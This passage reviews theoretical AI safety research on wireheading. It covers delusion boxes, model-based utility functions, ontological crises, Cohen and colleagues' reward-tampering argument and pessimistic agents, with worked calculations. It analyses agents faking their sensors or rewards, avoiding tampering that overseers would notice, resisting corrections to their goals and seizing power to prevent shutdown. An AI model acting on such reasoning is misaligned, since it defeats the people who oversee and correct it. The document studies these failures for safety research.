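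The other agents face harder choices. A goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal in the world, if that is safe enough. A prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to spot danger, but each look risks a wrong prediction. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since the simpleton would learn nothing, but keeping it intact is not enough to satisfy the agent.

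Trying to survive can also limit what an agent learns. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the survival agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action. After enough deletions, the agent never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless or even useful.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that whether an agent avoids death can depend on the range of its rewards. The paper defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations, which in AIXI's mathematics is equivalent to a reward of 0 for ever. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards run from 0 to 1, but seeks it if all rewards are negative. Ring and Orseau's result similarly depends on the reward range, because the simpleton's reward of 0 is the lowest on their scale.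 If rewards ran from −1 to 0, it would be the highest, and the agent would have no reason to protect its code.

An agent that has to learn about its environment might protect itself less than the survival result suggests. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent will end up behaving like a fully informed one. However, Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying tends to zero along the path it actually takes, even when the real risk does not. AIXI never observes its own death, so it lowers its estimate each time it survives a risk.

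### Dewey's reply

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent scores only its observations, but its history also contains its actions, including every program it has sent to the delusion box. A utility function could take these actions into account. Dewey (2011) relies on this in *Learning What to Value* when he argues that a well-designed utility function would discount readings from sensors the agent has altered.

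Two histories can end with the same picture of a clean floor. In one, the robot mopped for ten steps while the box passed everything on unchanged. In the other, the robot set the box to output the picture. Ring and Orseau's function assigns the maximum value to both pictures and ranks the second history higher because its picture came sooner. A function of the kind Dewey has in mind would assign no value to the second picture, so the robot would mop. The two papers are consistent because Ring and Orseau's result concerns a narrower class of functions.

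*Embedded Agency* (2019) applies the present-utility premise to a reward-issuing module inside an agent. An agent that wants the module's output to be high has a motive to take control of the module, even if it punishes tampering. An agent that scores its plans with the module as it is now has no such motive, but someone still has to specify what the module should value.

The reply assumes that tampering leaves a trace in the history, but some tampering doesn't. If somebody else put a photograph over the lens before the robot was switched on, the robot's history might exactly match that of a robot in a clean room, and any function of the history would then give both the same value. The reply is stronger when the agent does the tampering itself, because the history includes its actions.

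Even then, the tampering may be hard to recognise. Ring and Orseau's agent has to learn which part of its action programs the box. The designer would have to know this in advance, or write a function that works out from the history which actions affect the sensors. A list of forbidden actions would not be enough if the agent could find a new way to alter its camera.

When the function discounts readings, the agent must still have a sensible estimate of what it can no longer see. Suppose the function ignores altered readings and scores an unseen floor as 0.5. A robot whose trusted readings gave the floor a score of 0.3 could then gain 0.2 by disabling its camera. To remove this incentive, the function has to keep the score at 0.3 until there is reason to think the floor has changed. The function then scores the agent's best estimate of the floor rather than the camera image, which is close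 to Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from a learned model of the environment.

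## An agent whose goal refers to its own model of the world

An agent cannot score the world directly, because it has only a record of its actions and observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that the agent instead infer a model of its environment from this record, then compute utility from the state of the world as the model represents it. Hibbard calls this a model-based utility function and argues that an agent with one would not use Ring and Orseau's delusion box to deceive itself.

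The idea came from his own motives. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight and silent, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs, and he judged how they were doing from his mental model of the house. Watching a film that evening would change what he saw, but he would use it to update his model of a make-believe world, not his beliefs about the dogs.

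### From the record to a score

Let h be the agent's record of actions and observations. The agent considers programs q that might have produced the observations, and picks the most probable:

λ(h) = the program q with the largest P(h | q) × ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the record h. ρ(q) is the probability the agent assigned to q before it had observed anything. Hibbard sets ρ(q) to 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves ρ(q).

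Suppose an agent receives a string of 1s and 0s. One program produces a 1 with probability 0.8. Another tosses a fair coin and is three bits shorter, so it starts out eight times as probable. If eight of the first ten observations are 1s, the record is about 6.9 times as probable under the longer program. This is less than eight, so the agent still favors the fair coin. If eight of the next ten observations are also 1s, the ratio rises to about 47 and the agent switches to the longer program.

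The chosen program, q₀, has internal states that the observations may not show. Let z be one possible history of these hidden states, and let u(h, z) be the utility of that history together with the record. The utility of the record alone is then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z)

Each possible hidden history counts in proportion to its probability, as in the expected-utility formula.

The cleaning robot's record may end with the same picture of a clean floor whether it mopped or held a photograph in front of the camera. If its model gives a 90 per cent chance that the floor is clean after mopping and 5 per cent after using the photograph, the two records have utilities of 0.9 and 0.05. Dewey wanted a utility function that would stop relying on altered sensors. With this agent, designers don't have to list the forbidden alterations, because it learns how its actions affect its sensors along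 with how everything else works.

Using only the most probable program also helps with the chess machine's problem. That machine was 99.99 per cent sure what a win was, but it still tampered because it would gain enormous utility if the wrong idea were true. Hibbard's agent would ignore the less probable idea. But it would also ignore reasonable doubts, so if the most probable program is wrong, no other program offsets the error.

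### A lamp that can change every four steps

Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives two examples. The second involves a variable with two values, such as a lamp that is on or off. The lamp keeps its state for four steps, and then a fair coin decides its next state. At each step the agent bets on the lamp's next state. Its utility is 1 if the bet matches the lamp and 0 otherwise.

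The agent sees the lamp through a sensor. It can switch on a simple delusion box, which makes the sensor report whatever the agent chooses. Two other hidden variables count the steps, so an agent that has learned the model knows when the next toss is due, but not its result.

| State the agent bets on | Chance of a correct bet if it watches the lamp | Chance if the box is always on |
|---|---|---|
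| First step after the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second step | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third step | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fourth step | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Suppose the agent looks just after a toss and sees that the lamp is on. Its model gives a probability of 1 that the lamp will be on at the next step, so a bet on "on" has a utility of 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. With the box always on, the probability is 0.5 and either bet has a utility of 0.5. The agent could make the sensor report "on" at every step, but this would not help, because the utility depends on the lamp, not the report.

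The result reverses if the bet has to match the sensor's report, because the agent could then bet "on", make the box report "on", and be right every time.

| What the bet has to match | Watch the lamp | Keep the box on |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The sensor's report | 0.875 | 1 |

### How much the agent has to look

An agent that never looks at the lamp averages 0.5. An agent that looks once after each toss learns all it needs for the next three bets. It could use the box on the other three steps and still average 0.875. The utility function therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid delusion only when delusion would deprive it of information.

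Hibbard's first example leaves less room for this. Three hidden variables run through a cycle of seven configurations, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent has to match the one variable that neither of its two sensors shows, so it must infer its value from the other two. Hibbard calculates that the agent is right on 99 per cent of steps if it watches and 50 per cent if it keeps the box on. Even one step with the box on makes its estimates slightly worse.

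A simpler case shows how an agent's predictions get worse the longer it stops observing the world. Suppose a lamp has a 1 per cent chance of switching at each step, and the agent bets on the state it last saw. After n steps the bet is right with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2, which is 99 per cent after one step, 91 per cent after ten and 57 per cent after a hundred. A short spell of delusion therefore makes little difference, but over a long one the agent loses most of what it could have gained by watching.

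Hibbard's general explanation is that agents with model-based utility functions must sharpen their probabilities to maximise utility, and so must keep observing. This is true of bets, where the goal is to be right, but it needs qualifying for other goals because the formula assigns no utility to certainty itself. Suppose one of two tiles is dirty and the cleaning robot has time to mop only one. Using its camera to find the dirty tile raises the chance of a clean floor from 50 to 100 per cent. If the robot has no time to mop at all, looking is worth nothing, because the floor will be dirty either way. Putting a photograph over the lens would gain it nothing either, so the robot has no reason to deceive itself, but it also has no reason to keep the camera clear.

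Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and has not proved the result for a broad class of agents. The examples also depend on several assumptions, and the result changes when one of them doesn't hold.

### A description that matches the wrong thing

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the utility function can refer directly to a model that the designer supplies. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. The physical world falls in between, so the designer can write a description, which might include text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers, for the agent to match to something in its learned model. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise,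 which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

In the lamp example, the description "the environment variable that is observed" fits exactly one variable. In the first example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed" by either sensor. If the true model had a fourth variable that the sensors did not show, this description would fit two variables, and the agent would have no way to choose between them. If a description fits nothing, Hibbard expects the agent to fail or to go on searching. A function that gives every future the same score would leave the agent with no preference between mopping and standing still.

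A wrong match is harder to notice. Suppose the designer describes the kitchen floor with a few pictures of grey tiles, and the closest match in the robot's model is the garage floor. The robot will watch the garage floor carefully, avoid deceiving itself about it, and keep it spotless. The kitchen floor will stay dirty even though the robot predicts and plans correctly.

The robot may also resist a correction. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that every learned model is an approximation, so a utility function computed from it is one too, and the agent should update both as it learns more. But an agent that judges its options by its present utility function may expect an update to lower its score. If the update would make the robot clean the kitchen instead of the garage, the garage would get dirty, so the robot has a reason to remove the update from its program. Hibbard describes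 this as an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. The present-utility premise protects a correct goal from tampering, but it also protects this mistaken one.

### A model that mistakes the sensor for the goal

The lamp agent's refusal to use the box depends on its model having separate variables for the lamp and the sensor. Hibbard gives the agent a training period in which its only aim is to learn the model, and it can try the box then. It sees the sensor change, switches on the box for a step or two to hide the lamp, and switches it off. The sensor returns to the value it had before the box was on. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so the agent adds a variable for the lamp.

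An agent that had never tried the box would have less reason to add this variable. While the box is off, the sensor and the lamp always agree, and a program with one variable for both is shorter, so Hibbard's formula favours it. The goal can refer to different things in two models that fit the same record. If the agent matches "the variable that is observed" to the sensor and later learns what the box does, it expects a utility of 1 from delusion and 0.875 from watching, as in the bottom row of the second table. Experimenting with the means of tampering can therefore make an agent safer, provided it does so before it starts pursuing its goal.

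*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* states the gap more generally by dividing the state of the world into an inner state and the agent's self-delusion. For a chess agent, the inner state includes the position on the board, and the self-delusion is the state of its sensors. Hibbard's argument works for utility functions that depend only on the inner state. But the state of the world also includes the sensors, so a utility function over whole states can give a high score to a sensor that reports good news, thereby endorsing self-delusion directly. The premise that the goal is about the world must therefore be narrowed to the part of the world that the designer cares about, and the agent's model must keep that part separate from the agent's instruments.

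### A world without chance

If the lamp followed a fixed pattern, an agent that had learned the pattern could predict every step without looking. It would score 1 with the box on or off. Hibbard accepts that in a deterministic environment, once the agent has an accurate model, a model-based utility function values continued observation no more than not observing. He replies that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent can predict it perfectly.

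Losing this assumption does less damage than a wrong match, since it leaves the agent indifferent to delusion rather than attracted to it. However, Hibbard's reply covers fewer cases than it seems to, because it depends on the agent's own model containing randomness relevant to the goal. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that the lamp never changes. It sees no benefit in looking again, so it may switch on the box or let its sensor break. It then expects a utility of 1 per step but gets 0.5, and it never receives the observation that would correct its model.

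### When the model's basic concepts change

An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects that its model uses to describe the world. As the agent learns, it may replace its ontology, and a goal stated in the old terms may then have no clear meaning in the new ones. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and might not appear at all. Its predictions improve, but its utility function still refers to atoms, which its new model may not contain.

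A goal about observations would survive this change, because the agent's sensors produce the same kinds of signal whatever theory it holds. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids ontological crises in this way, but he finds the solution unsatisfactory because reward is only a proxy, which the agent may try to manipulate. So designers face a trade-off, because replacing an observation-based goal with a model-based one stops the agent from succeeding by delusion but means the goal can lose its meaning when the theory changes.

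In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which is square 4. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's method looks for a translation from the new squares to the old ones that lets either model replace the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, makes a move in that model and translates back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program improved random guesses step by step, and the translation below is the best result of ten runs. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal.

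| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the translation sends the agent to the new right end, as most people would expect. The other goal is less clear, because the old square 3 was both the third from the left and the second from the right. In the longer corridor these are different squares, and the translation picks the second from the right. If the designer chose square 3 because a charging point was there, third from the left, the agent will stop in the wrong place. The translation uses only the structure of the two models, which doesn't include the designer's reason for wanting that square.

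De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same.

Yampolskiy lists ontological crises among the routes to wireheading, and suggests that a clever agent might change its ontology on purpose to disable part of its reward mechanism. An agent that applies its present utility function has no general reason to do this, since it would expect the change to make it worse at its present goal. The danger is greater when the agent changes its theory to describe the world better and has no fixed rule for translating its goal. It then has to choose among several readings of the goal without a utility function that can rank them, and it might settle on whichever is easiest to satisfy. De Blanc suggests that, before anyone turns the agent on, a procedure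 should translate the goal into every ontology the agent might adopt, so that the agent never has to choose a reading itself.

Some goals should be easier than others to carry over to a new model of the world. *Embedded Agency* observes that people keep their values through radical changes in their understanding of physics because those values do not refer to the lowest level of description. For example, someone who wants a chair can still want it after learning about quantum mechanics.

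Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions under which a concept is certain to carry over. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variables must account for everything that connects the two parts. The first agent can then be sure that its concept is a function of the other's if, and only if, the concept meets two conditions:

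- Given the value of the concept, the two parts are independent of each other.
- Either part alone is enough to work out the value of the concept.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and once the temperature is fixed, the detailed motions in two well-separated portions are roughly independent. The theorem allows for these small errors. So if de Blanc's agent had a goal about temperature itself, and not about the atoms from which it calculated temperature, the goal should survive the move to quantum physics.

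*Math for AI safety* (2026), which presents open problems to mathematicians, calls this work "a first answer" to the question of whether two models that predict equally well must be translatable into each other. The work solves only part of de Blanc's problem. The theorem requires both models to make the same predictions about the two parts, but an agent often changes its theory because the new one predicts better. Many goals also fail the second condition. For example, you can't tell whether one tile is dirty by looking at another, although two cameras pointed at the same tile would each show it. Even a perfect translation would preserve an existing mistake, such as a goal that the agent had already matched to its camera.

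### One error in a hundred

Yampolskiy's objection about 99 per cent accuracy rests on his broader claim that no model of the real world could be accurate enough. He argues that the universe is chaotic, so an agent can at best predict the future with high probability. In the story of Gandhi's pill, Gandhi somehow knows exactly what the pill does, but a real agent would have to analyse the pill and might get it wrong. He therefore expects a machine that misjudges even one in a hundred changes to itself to go astray almost at once.

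If the errors are independent, the arithmetic supports his argument. The chance of at least one error passes 50 per cent after 69 decisions about self-modification and 99 per cent after 459. But an error need not lead to wireheading, since the agent might instead turn down a useful change or accept one that makes it slightly slower.

Errors are also more likely when the options are close. Suppose the ten-game chess machine estimates the effect of each change with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of half a win. If a change would lose it 0.05 wins, it will accept the change about 46 per cent of the time. Replacing its utility function with "always 1" would lose it eight wins, or 16 standard deviations, so it would practically never make that mistake. If 2 per cent of its decisions involve a difference of 0.05 wins and the rest a difference of eight, it chooses wrongly about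 1 per cent of the time but still does not wirehead.

This defence works only for random errors. A machine whose model equates the lamp with the sensor may judge 99 out of 100 changes correctly and still get every decision about the sensor wrong. An accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether an agent's errors are random or systematic.

Small errors could also add up. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, tested this by adding imperfections to Everitt and colleagues' mathematical model. Their results are limits on how badly the agent can perform. The figures below apply their formulas to an agent that can earn at most 1 per step and discounts each later step by a further factor of 0.9, so its future is worth at most 10.

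| Imperfection | Limit on the loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Chooses plans up to 0.01 worse than the best | 0.01 at first, about 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45 and all 10 by step 67 |
| Has a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 at any step |
| Has predicted probabilities that are wrong by up to 1 percentage point | about 1.65 at any step |

The values in the first row grow because of discounting. At the first step, a loss at step 67 counts for only about a thousandth of its full size, so an agent that tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 at that point may accept a change that ruins everything from step 67 onwards. The agents in the other two rows always choose the best plan by their own slightly mistaken standards. They never accept a change that looks worse to them, so the ability to modify themselves does not increase their worst possible loss.

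The limit in the last row, where the damage does not grow, may not cover Yampolskiy's agent. He too describes mistakes of prediction, but that row assumes that every prediction is nearly right, and his agent might be completely wrong about one pill in a hundred. Tětek and colleagues also stress that their figures are for the worst case, so an agent with these flaws need not do so badly. Their results make his conclusion less certain without refuting it. They also point to a different danger, in which an agent that chooses a little carelessly drifts away from its goal over many steps.

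Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies to objections of this kind, though he does not mention Yampolskiy. He agrees that his design needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

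The reply is right that inaccuracy is a problem for every agent that plans, not a special weakness of model-based utility. Designers would also probably notice crude mistakes about everyday objects early, while they could still correct them. But an agent can know all about pistols and hair dryers and still have matched its goal to the wrong variable, and that mistake need not produce a single wrong prediction. The lamp agent that aims at its sensor's report knows what the lamp is doing until it switches on the box, and afterwards it predicts its observations perfectly.

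Two years later, in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) considered an agent that takes its values from people and might raise its score by changing what they want. His design gives a value of 0 to past actions that did this, and relies on the agent's model to recognise similar actions in future. He found it hard to imagine a proof that the model would always recognise them, but thought it might be possible to estimate the probability. The estimate would depend on how well the model generalises from past manipulation to methods that nobody has tried.

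## A box that displays a number: when two accounts of the reward fit the same evidence

Hibbard's lamp agent became safer by trying out its delusion box, but its designer had already given it a goal about the lamp. When an agent must infer its goal from the rewards it receives, the same kind of experiment can lead it to tamper with the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make this argument about advanced agents that plan in an unknown environment, in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*.

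The main example avoids the usual problem of a badly chosen proxy by assuming a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera photographs the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The designer hopes the agent will learn which actions raise the number and therefore make the world better.

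In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen describes two models the agent might form of where its reward comes from:

- **The box model:** the reward is the number on the box, so it depends on the state of the world.
- **The camera model:** the reward is the number the camera sees.

Cohen calls the box model "distal" and the camera model "proximal", because the camera is nearer to the agent's own computation. Other models are nearer still, such as one in which the reward is the number passing down the wire behind the camera. An agent sure of the box model would do what the designer wants, but one sure of the camera model could instead show the camera a piece of paper with a 1 on it and expect the same reward.

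### What the record of rewards leaves open

Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of the two models after the agent has seen a record of rewards:

P(box | record) / P(camera | record) = [P(box) / P(camera)] × [P(record | box) / P(record | camera)]

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward equally well, so the last fraction is 1 and the agent ends with the ratio it started with.

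The record can still rule out other models. Suppose the box always shows one of ten numbers, and in a third model the reward is picked at random from those ten. The box and camera models give each reward in the record a probability of 1, because it matches the number displayed, while the random model gives it a probability of 1 in 10.

| Model | Probability at the start | Probability after three rewards |
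|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.4 | 0.799 |
| Camera | 0.1 | 0.200 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Three rewards almost eliminate the random model, but the box model is still four times as probable as the camera model, and this ratio would be the same after a million rewards.

Reasoning harder does not help the agent choose between the models, because a more intelligent agent would only calculate the same ratio more reliably. The agent is in the same position as the tester who watched the chess machine's honest games, except that the unknown is its own reward. Intelligence does help it think of an experiment that would tell the models apart.

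### When covering the display is worth the cost

The agent can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The box model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera model predicts 1. The reward depends on what the camera sees, so this test could only favour the camera model. The agent receives 1 and discards the box model.

Whether the test is worth running depends on what the agent expects to gain. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step. Making the paper costs 2 points of lost reward, after which the agent has N steps left. If the camera model is right, the agent can leave the paper in place and gain an extra 0.4 per step. If the box model is right, it takes the paper down and goes back to work. Let p be the probability it gives to the camera model. It runs the test if

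p × 0.4 × N > 2

With p at 0.2 and 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 80 points for a cost of 2.

| Steps left | Gain if the camera model is right | The agent tests if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 100 per cent (so never) |
| 100 | 40 | 5 per cent |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.5 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 0.0005 per cent |

A short horizon therefore protects the designer, but the agent may be able to lengthen it. Cohen imagines an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour and can stop the clock from ever signalling that the hour is up. He advises designers to judge whether a horizon is safe by how long the agent would need to break the clock.

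The threat of shutdown also deters the agent. Suppose people might catch it during the test and switch it off for good, so it gets no more reward. With p at 0.2 and 1,000 steps left, the test is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 11 per cent. A longer horizon hardly changes this figure, because it increases the loss from shutdown as well as the gain from the test. The agent therefore has a reason to look for a test that nobody will notice. Cohen expects it to avoid conspicuous tampering until people can no longer stop it.

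The agent might not even have to run the test. If a moth settles on the lens and the program reads 0.8 as 0.3, the agent gets a reward of 0.3, which contradicts the box model.

### Six assumptions

In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restates the assumptions behind the 2022 argument. In plainer words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
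2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no large initial bias against the camera model.
4. A test that separates the two models is possible and costs little, whichever model is right.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

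The conclusion that the agent will test the models and then tamper depends on the first four assumptions. In the calculation above, assumption 1 includes the camera model among the agent's hypotheses, assumption 2 makes the agent compare the gain with the loss, assumption 3 keeps p from being tiny, and assumption 4 keeps the loss small. The further conclusion that the agent will overcome human resistance, with catastrophic results, also requires assumptions 5 and 6.

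Assumption 3 matters a great deal because the evidence leaves the prior ratio unchanged. Cohen accepts that the assumption would probably fail for an agent that had only ever played chess. Such an agent can explain its rewards by supposing that the world is a chessboard and that winning brings reward. The rival explanation requires a planet, a computer that simulates the game, and a memory cell that records the result.

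Suppose each extra bit of length halves a model's prior probability, as in Hibbard's formula. A rival model that is 30 bits longer then starts out about a billion times less probable, and an agent with a million steps left would not test it. But an agent that works in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the camera model might take only three extra bits, which would make p 1 in 9. With the values used above, eight extra bits are enough to deter an agent with 1,000 steps left from testing, and 18 are enough for a million steps. Each time the horizon doubles, it takes roughly one more bit to deter the agent.

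Cohen defends assumption 3 by comparing such a bias to dogmatism. An agent that dismissed the camera model without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable ideas too, which would make it less competent. This is a good reason not to expect the bias to arise by accident. It does not rule out a designer building in a bias on this one question, although the designer would need a way to tell the agent which models to distrust.

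He personally estimates a 10 per cent chance that at least one assumption fails in every dangerously advanced agent built by people who are not trying to avoid the problem. He deliberately biased his estimates towards optimism. He considers assumptions 2, 3 and 4 the most likely to fail in a large share of agents.

### Why the designer cannot settle the question

To show the agent that its reward depends on the state of the world rather than on the number it sees, the designer needs a case where the two differ, so the display or the camera's view of it has to be wrong. But if the designer changes nothing else, the agent receives the wrong number as its reward, which supports the camera model.

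The designer could also correct the reward by typing it on a keyboard. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the designer covers the display with a 1 but types 0.6 as the agent's reward. The simple camera model now fails, because it predicted 1. But a slightly longer model fits every reward so far: the reward is the number somebody types or, if nobody types one, the number the camera sees. An agent that adopts this model has a reason to take over the keyboard.

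One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested covering the display a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen imagined a button for this purpose. The box model would stay the same, but the camera model would need an extra clause about the button. Enough extra clauses might make the camera model so complicated that the agent ignores it, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this could work. The approach looks less promising against a model in which the reward is whatever number finally reaches the agent's memory. Every correction has to reach the memory too, so that model never needs an extra clause.

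Recordings of human behaviour are ambiguous in a similar way. An agent that infers its goal from them may conclude that people act for their own benefit, or that they act so that the recordings reach the machine. Cohen and colleagues describe the general problem as an inability to separate "the message from the referent".

### An agent that plans for the worst

Two years before the box argument, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had designed an agent that breaks assumption 2. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a chosen fraction β. It then takes the plan with the best worst case among them:

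chosen plan = argmax_π min_ν V(π, ν)

Here π is a plan, ν is one of the models the agent has kept, and V(π, ν) is the reward the model predicts for the plan.

Suppose β is 0.95. The box model has a probability of only 0.8, so the agent keeps the camera model as well. It has 1,000 steps left, and the number on the box will fall to 0.1 if it stops working.

| Plan | Reward if the box model is right | Reward if the camera model is right | Expected reward | Worst case |
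|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Test, then do what pays best | 598 | 998 | 678 | 598 |
| Cover the display for good | 98 | 998 | 278 | 98 |

An agent that maximises expected reward runs the test. The pessimistic agent works instead, because it would lose 2 points by running the test if the box model were right.

Cohen and Hutter also prove a more general result about any event that has never happened, such as the agent covering the display. The agent can form a model that matches the true environment until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. No evidence can distinguish this model from the truth beforehand, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent is likely to keep the model and avoid the event because its worst case is 0. This agent is restrained by the same ambiguity that led the ordinary agent to tamper. The designer does not have to describe the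 event in advance, but it must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the agent initially gives the zero-reward model a probability of w, the chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to keep this limit at 1 per cent. With β at 0.95, the limit is 50,000, which guarantees nothing. Having a trusted mentor choose the actions for a long period can help, because it gives the agent evidence for the true environment before it acts alone.

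The agent also needs a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. Suppose a new way of working has a 90 per cent chance of earning 0.7 per step and a 10 per cent chance of earning 0.5. It averages 0.68, but an agent with β at 0.95 judges it by the worse outcome and stays with its present 0.6. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks the mentor to act when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst case of 0. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails at random and heads gives more reward, the agent learns to favour heads.

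These results hold only in the long run, and the agent would need too much computation to build except with very simple models. Cohen told Hear This Idea that RAMBO, a practical system developed independently by Marc Rigter and colleagues, uses a similar approach. One neural network chooses actions to raise the predicted reward, while another adjusts the model of the world to lower it, keeping the model consistent with past data. Cohen thought it plausible that a larger version could be both safe and superhuman, but he would still prefer developers to build only systems that imitate people.

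Pessimism fails if the agent no longer keeps any model that counts against tampering. If the camera model had a probability of 0.8 and β were 0.75, the agent would keep only the camera model and cover the display. The general theorem also gives no protection once the event has a precedent, for example if the mentor once covered the display to clean the box. Cohen and Hutter discuss wireheading only informally and do not claim to have settled the question.

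### Objections to the argument

Some objections concern the step from tampering to catastrophe. In a summary that The Decoder reprinted, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never stop trying to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, and would compete with people for all usable energy. An interviewer objected that rewriting a line of its own code would be easier for the agent than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would then shut the agent down, so it would also have to secure its position.

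The reply explains why the agent would want some protection, but not an unlimited amount. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 1 for each of the next million steps, with a one in a million chance of losing everything. Cutting that risk to one in ten million would raise its expected reward by only 0.9. If the attempt carried even a one in a million chance of provoking a successful shutdown, the expected loss would be greater than the gain. Cohen accepts that untried actions become less attractive once things are going extremely well. The catastrophic conclusion therefore holds only if the agent can acquire more power at almost no risk to itself, which is a strong reading of assumptions 5 and 6.

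Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that training a system with reward does not necessarily make it seek reward. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must use the score to work out what counts as success in each game, and Cohen argues that this amounts to deliberately maximising reward.

Cohen's example shows that the agent must learn from the score, but not that it must value the score itself. An agent could believe that the number on the box is what matters, and that its reward equals this number unless something covers the display. The reward would also be 1 under that belief when the paper is in place, so the test does not refute it. If the agent still gives this belief a probability of 0.8, leaving the paper up has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.28 per step, against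 0.6 for working. The agent would tamper only if it were more than about 56 per cent sure that the number the camera sees is what matters.

Cohen and colleagues have an answer to this too, since no observation can refute the idea that people wanted only to send the reward. But the outcome then depends on the agent's prior beliefs. The test leads directly to tampering only if the agent's goal is the reward it receives, and the premise here is that its goal is about the world.

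## A chess agent that learns its goal from rewards it can fake

An agent whose goal is the reward it receives can get more of it by showing a camera a piece of paper with a 1 on it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes a chess agent with a different goal. This agent assumes there is a true utility function it does not know, treats each reward as evidence about that function, and tries to bring about states with high utility under it. Researchers call this approach value learning. The paper uses an ordinary reward signal as the evidence and calls its version value reinforcement learning.

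The designer of such an agent only has to reward good results, whereas Hibbard's design requires writing a utility function over the agent's internal model. But the paper's first result is that, without a further restriction, the agent wireheads just as readily as one that pursues reward directly.

### The reward before and after tampering

The chess agent knows how the pieces move but not what it is supposed to achieve. A judge looks at the state of the world, s, and scores it with the true utility function u*, giving 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise. This score is the inner reward:

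ř = u*(s)

The agent never sees the inner reward. It sees the observed reward, which has passed through its own sensors:

r = d(ř)

Here d is the self-delusion function, which describes what the agent has done to those sensors. If the agent has left them alone, d returns the inner reward unchanged. If the agent has reprogrammed them to report a win, d returns 1 for every inner reward.

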